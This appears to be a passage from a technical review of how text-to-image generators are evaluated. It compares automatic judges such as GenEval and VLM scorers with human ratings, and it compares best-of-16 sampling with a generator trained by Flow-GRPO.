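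The generators were then compared in a live vote on Arena, where FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202 on the Elo scale. That 69-point gain corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. This is the strongest human evidence for any of these remedies, because the voters wrote their own prompts and didn't know which generator had made each image. The version without exploit checks or averaging reached 1,190, and the 12-point difference between the two versions is within the margin of error.

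The recipe improved a stronger generator, Ideogram 4, by only about 20 points. Training it on the Arena preference model without the VLM content checks made it much worse, with a win rate of 26.6% against the original as judged by Gemini. As with Hong and colleagues' larger model, a one-sided reward harmed the better generator more.

### Checking one proxy with another

Most of these studies use other automatic scorers to decide whether a remedy worked. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), which changes how GRPO limits each update, even calls its combination of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward a "gold score". Such a check can catch errors specific to the training reward, as when HPSv3 falls while GenEval rises, but not errors that the scorers share.

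Image-quality checks can miss malformed objects. *Flow-GRPO* uses DeQA scores as evidence that the KL penalty preserves image quality, but in Hong and colleagues' test DeQA was no better than guessing at telling sound images from malformed ones. GARDO's checks include an aesthetic predictor that ranked the malformed image higher in most pairs. Good results on these two scores are therefore weak evidence that the generator has not started to draw extra limbs.

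The human evaluations don't show how CLIP's weakness at counting affects a generator trained on it. Voters in Arena and annotators in Ba and colleagues' study gave overall verdicts, which mix fidelity with beauty. Kim and colleagues asked about fidelity separately but didn't report the results for counting prompts on their own. Training might make the generator worse at counting, or it might only fail to improve it. To find out, people would have to count the objects in the generator's images before and after training.

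## Automatic judges checked again by people

An automatic judge that agreed well with people when it was new may not agree with them later, even if nobody changes it. One reason is that generators improve and make images unlike those researchers tested the judge on. The images may also no longer be ordinary samples. If a VLM has picked each image from 16 candidates, the wrong ones it picked tend to have errors that VLMs overlook, so a VLM judge will probably miss more errors than usual.

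A short formula helps with both cases. Let $h$ be the share of a generator's images that people call correct. Let $s$ be the share of these correct images that the judge passes, and $f$ the share of the wrong images that it passes. The judge then reports a score of

$$R = hs + (1-h)f$$

Failing correct images lowers the average score by $h(1-s)$, and passing wrong ones raises it by $(1-h)f$. If these amounts are equal, the average score is exactly right, even if many individual verdicts are wrong.

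### GenEval on newer generators

When GenEval came out in 2023, its verdicts matched people's on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the human raters all agreed. In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues published a new check of GenEval on eight generators released since 2022. Three people judged each image, giving 23,226 annotations in total. They answered separate questions about whether the image matched the prompt and whether the objects were well formed, which made them less likely to mark down an ugly image for fidelity. The table shows the results in percent. Differences here and below are calculated from unrounded figures.

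| Generator | GenEval | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| BAGEL | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

GenEval's scores were within about three points of human scores for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. GenEval also ranked Gemini below Qwen-Image and BAGEL, while people ranked it first. New generators often beat the previous best GenEval score by only two or three points, so errors this large can easily reverse a comparison. With longer, rewritten prompts, people judged at least 94.8% of images correct for each of the last four generators in the table. This leaves GenEval little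 room to measure further progress.

Kamath and colleagues attribute GenEval's problems to its COCO-trained detector and its use of CLIP to classify colours, because newer generators' images look less and less like COCO photographs.

That explanation is plausible, but the growing gap doesn't prove it. If GenEval always passed 80% of correct images and 19% of wrong ones, whichever generator made them, the formula would give Stable Diffusion 2.1 44.9% and Gemini 75.8%, almost exactly the scores GenEval reported. Such a judge would agree with people on about 80% of images from either generator. The gap would still grow, because a better generator makes fewer wrong images, leaving fewer wrongly passed images to offset the wrongly failed ones. Under the same assumption, Qwen-Image would score 75.4%, but GenEval gave it 81.4%. GenEval's error rates therefore do vary between generators, but not simply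 with the generators' age.

The evidence of drift is better for VLM judges. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three versions of Qwen's VLM, released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each version had a high AUROC on generators released before it and a lower one on those released after it. Unlike an average score, AUROC doesn't change just because more of the images are correct. But newer generators might also make subtler errors, which would be harder for any judge to detect. Soft-TIFA, which asks about each element of the prompt separately, lost less accuracy on the newer generators.

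A smaller audit also suggests that GenEval fails many correct images. In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recheck 227 images from their own system that GenEval had failed. GPT-5.5 passed 190 of them (84%), including 104 of the 131 colour failures and 35 of the 41 counting failures. If it was right every time, the system's GenEval score should have been about 98% instead of 90%. But GPT-5.5 is also an automatic judge, and it checked only images that GenEval had failed, so the audit could raise the score but never lower it.

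### People's verdicts on GenEval 2

GenEval 2 is harder because its prompts combine up to ten elements. Kamath and colleagues had people check images generated from these prompts. The table shows the percentage of elements of each kind that were correct and the percentage of images in which every element was correct. Attributes include materials and patterns as well as colours.

| Generator | Objects | Attributes | Counts | Positions | Actions | Whole image |
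|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 55.1 | 30.4 | 22.3 | 11.7 | 17.8 | 2.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 88.4 | 68.3 | 55.6 | 37.0 | 44.4 | 15.3 |
| BAGEL | 92.9 | 75.9 | 55.6 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 16.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1 | 85.6 | 70.3 | 60.2 | 71.1 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0 | 91.4 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 86.7 | 31.0 |

The best generators nearly always drew the right objects and usually gave them the right attributes, but they got about 30% of the counts wrong. Many of their attribute errors were binding errors. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts got 35.8% of images entirely right, the highest share in the study.

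We would expect low scores for whole images when each element can fail separately. Gemini got 84.4% of elements right. If its errors were independent, it would get every element right in 60% of images for three-element prompts, 36% for six elements and 18% for ten. Human judges found 58%, 36% and 4%. Independent errors explain the results for the shorter prompts well, but Gemini did worse than expected on the longest ones, perhaps because those prompts contain more of the harder elements, such as counts and positions. Each of the judges' percentages comes from only about 50 images.

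More recent GenEval 2 scores come from Soft-TIFA's geometric mean, which is higher than the share of images that people judge correct. In tests by Mun and colleagues, single images from FLUX.2-dev scored 42.1%, and those from the smaller FLUX.2-klein-9B scored 34.2%. Using a VLM to pick the best of 32 klein images raised klein's score to 41.6%.

EPIC, their own system, reached 71.5% with the same generator. It turns the prompt into a fixed list of requirements and checks each image against the list, mostly with detectors and similar tools. If a requirement fails, it edits the image or generates a new one. Counting improved most, from 57.6% to 85.0%, while actions rose only from 37.6% to 41.6%. People didn't judge these images, but in a separate study on DrawBench, 25 volunteers compared EPIC's images with single images from the same generator. With ties counted as half, they preferred EPIC's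 match to the prompt 54.1% of the time, which was not statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the 71.5%, because DrawBench has more varied prompts, but it suggests ordinary users would notice a much smaller improvement.

Training can also raise GenEval 2 scores. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a VLM identify the wrong part of each image, then trained the generator on the difference between a description with the error and one with the correction. On prompts outside the training data, Qwen-Image-2512 rose from 31.8% to 49.0% and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 19.6% to 30.7%. The VLM that wrote the corrections belongs to the same family as the one in the benchmark's judge, so the generators might have learned that family's mistakes. Li and colleagues therefore added a judge from another family, which also showed clear gains for both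 generators. This makes the improvement more believable, although VLMs from different families can share errors.

### Best-of-16 against a trained generator

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares two ways of getting more correct images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The first generates 16 images with the original model and picks the best. The second generates a single image with a public version of the model trained with Flow-GRPO to raise its GenEval score.

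The test had 398 prompts outside the training data. Of these, 258 were for hard combinations of COCO objects, such as three objects of different colours, and 140 were for everyday objects that GenEval's detector can't recognise. Two automatic judges checked the images. The VLM judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered separate questions about each prompt. The detector judge applied GenEval's rules to boxes from a newer detector and used GenEval's CLIP classifier to identify colours. An image counted as correct only if both judges passed it.

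The main picker was a third model, InternVL3.5-8B, which scored each image the same way as VQAScore. A "perfect" picker chose an image that both judges passed whenever there was one.

| Method | COCO objects | Other objects | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one image | 27.2% | 67.1% | 41.2% |
| Original, best of 16 by PickScore | 31.7% | 73.9% | 46.5% |
| Original, best of 16 by CLIPScore | 33.3% | 72.7% | 47.2% |
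| Original, best of 16 by VLM | 46.0% | 82.3% | 58.8% |
| Original, best of 16 by perfect picker | 67.0% | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Trained, one image | 54.6% | 92.8% | 68.0% |
| Trained, best of 16 by VLM | 68.6% | 94.9% | 77.8% |

A perfect picker would have added 34 points to the original generator's accuracy. CLIPScore added six points and PickScore five, so both missed most of the available correct images. The VLM added nearly 18. On the prompts with COCO objects, even the GenEval reward picked slightly less accurately than the VLM, at 43.2% against 46.0%.

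Adding more candidates barely raised the VLM's accuracy, which reached only 60.3% with 32 images, well below the trained generator's 68.0%. Accuracy mostly levelled off instead of falling, so there was little sign of reward hacking at this scale.

Bhatnagar chose the VLM picker, the number of images to pick from (16) and the main test before generating any test images. On that test, best-of-16 was 9.3 points behind the trained generator, with a 95% interval from 5.7 to 12.8. But on the VLM judge's scores alone, best-of-16 was two points ahead, so people had to settle the question.

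### Why the two judges erred in opposite directions

For each prompt, people judged one image that the VLM had picked from 16 and one random image from the trained generator, without knowing which was which. The table compares their verdicts with the automatic judges' on the same 796 images. The last two columns show how often each automatic judge passed images that people called correct or wrong, first for best-of-16 and then for the trained generator.

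| Judged by | Best of 16 | Trained | Difference | Correct images passed | Wrong images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 | | |
| VLM judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% |
| Detector judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% |
| Both must pass | 58.0% | 68.1% | −10.1 | 77.9% / 87.4% | 11.0% / 7.3% |

Human raters judged the trained generator 5.5 points better than best-of-16, with an interval from 0.8 to 10.3. The detector judge doubled that gap because it marked 21% of the correct best-of-16 images as wrong, but only 10% of the correct images from the trained generator.

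Most of this imbalance came from colour. The detector judge's pass rate for correct images was about 21 points higher for the trained generator on prompts that mention a colour, and about five points higher on other prompts. The generator had trained against the same CLIP colour classifier, so it may have learned to draw colours that this classifier recognises easily. That can't be the whole explanation, because the imbalance remained when Bhatnagar switched to a colour classifier trained elsewhere. Perhaps the trained generator draws plainer colours, which would be easier for any classifier to recognise. Larger objects don't explain the imbalance, since the trained generator's objects were smaller on average.

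GenEval has the same bias. On the prompts with COCO objects, the official code and the version used for training passed 56% to 70% of the correct best-of-16 images, but 81% to 86% of the correct images from the trained generator. Flow-GRPO reached 95% on GenEval and Gemini only 75.4%, although people judged 93.1% of Gemini's images correct. The trained generator's higher score therefore partly reflects images that suit the detector, and is not evidence that it follows prompts better than Gemini.

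The VLM judge passed correct images from both systems at the same rate, but it also passed 34.7% of the wrong best-of-16 images, almost twice its rate for the trained generator's wrong images. In the formula, wrongly passed images add 10.3 points to the best-of-16 score and 4.5 to the trained generator's score. That difference is enough to cancel the gap people found.

Bhatnagar attributes this to another VLM having already preferred each of these wrong images to 15 others. Two more VLM judges, one from a different family and one four times as large, also passed too many of them, so using a bigger or unrelated VLM doesn't solve the problem. Part of the difference may instead come from the kind of error, since best-of-16's mistakes were often wrong positions, which may be harder for VLMs to detect in any image.

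The problem is worse when the automatic judge also selects the images, because any wrong image it accepts counts as a success. By the judges' scores, perfect selection needed only about eight images from the original generator to match one from the trained generator. But when people checked the images selected from sets of eight, the original generator was still 9.3 points behind.

### Where training helped

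The gap varies widely around its average, depending on the kind of prompt. The table shows best-of-16 minus the trained generator in percentage points, so a negative number means the trained generator did better.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Both judges | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of one object | 18 | −15.2 | 0.0 |
| Two kinds of object, each with a number | 60 | +19.3 | +18.3 |
| Three objects with different colours | 60 | −21.3 | −6.7 |
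| Two coloured objects outside COCO | 21 | −21.8 | 0.0 |
| Colour and position | 60 | −38.9 | −36.7 |
| Position of objects outside COCO | 19 | −33.8 | −36.8 |

Both the automatic judgements and people's ratings showed that training greatly improved object positions. For colour, the automatic judges measured a gap of about 21 points, but people saw little or none. On prompts with two numbers, such as "three books and four bottles", best-of-16 was clearly better than the trained generator. People judged only 18.3% of the trained generator's images for these prompts correct, possibly because its training prompts had asked for a number of only one kind of object.

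The trained generator beat best-of-16 by 37 points on the 79 prompts that specified a position. On the other 319, best-of-16 was ahead by 2.2 points, which is within sampling error. A second human check on new images found nearly the same gaps, 39 and 1.6 points.

In another check, people looked through up to eight of the original generator's images for a correct one. For prompts that didn't specify a position, three images were enough to match the trained generator. For prompts that did, people found a correct image only 51.9% of the time, while 92.4% of the trained generator's single images were correct. A better picker would help most with colours and counts, because the original generator often makes no image with the correct positions.

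The trained generator solved 20 prompts that the original failed to solve in 128 attempts. After 1,024 attempts, the original had solved only half of them.

Compute also matters when choosing between best-of-16 and training. Best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds per prompt, compared with 1.75 seconds for a single image, but training used about 2,000 GPU-hours. Bhatnagar estimates that training uses less compute overall after about 267,000 prompts.

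### Choosing a judge and checking it

Bhatnagar recommends using a judge of a different kind from both the reward and the picker, or checking the selected images by hand. The first option is difficult when the reward is a detector and the picker is a VLM, because neither of the usual kinds of judge is then independent. Requiring both kinds to pass an image doesn't solve this, because together they still reject too many of the original generator's correct images.

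Hand checks need to cover the images that the picker actually selected, not only random ones. If people label some images from each method, they can estimate $s$ and $f$ for that method and correct the judge's score:

$$h = \frac{R - f}{s - f}$$

For best-of-16 with the VLM judge, this gives $(0.771 - 0.347)/(0.950 - 0.347)$, or about 70%, which agrees with the human judgments. Using the 18.8% pass rate for the trained generator's wrong images gives 76.5%, which makes best-of-16 look slightly better than the trained generator, so error rates measured on one method's images can't safely be used to correct another method's score.

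A small human check may also be too noisy. Bhatnagar's original plan included a check of only 80 prompts, which found a gap of 1.3 points, with an interval from 8.8 points behind to 6.3 ahead. That check could not have detected the 5.5-point gap that people found with all 398 prompts.

The study has limits. Bhatnagar is its only author, and two researchers made nearly all the labels in the human checks, though they agreed on 98 of 100 images they both labelled. Bhatnagar decided to run these checks after seeing the main result. After correction for the number of tests, only the VLM judge's difference from people remained statistically significant, so the detector judge's error is less certain.

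The prompts also use the same template wording as the trained generator's training prompts, which may favour that generator. Ordinary users write more varied prompts and ask for positions at different rates, so the overall gap could be quite different on their prompts. With FLUX.1-dev, best-of-16 again scored well below a trained version, by 8.1 points, when the two judges were combined, but there was almost no difference under the VLM judge alone. Nobody has labelled those images, so it isn't known which judge was closer to human judgement.
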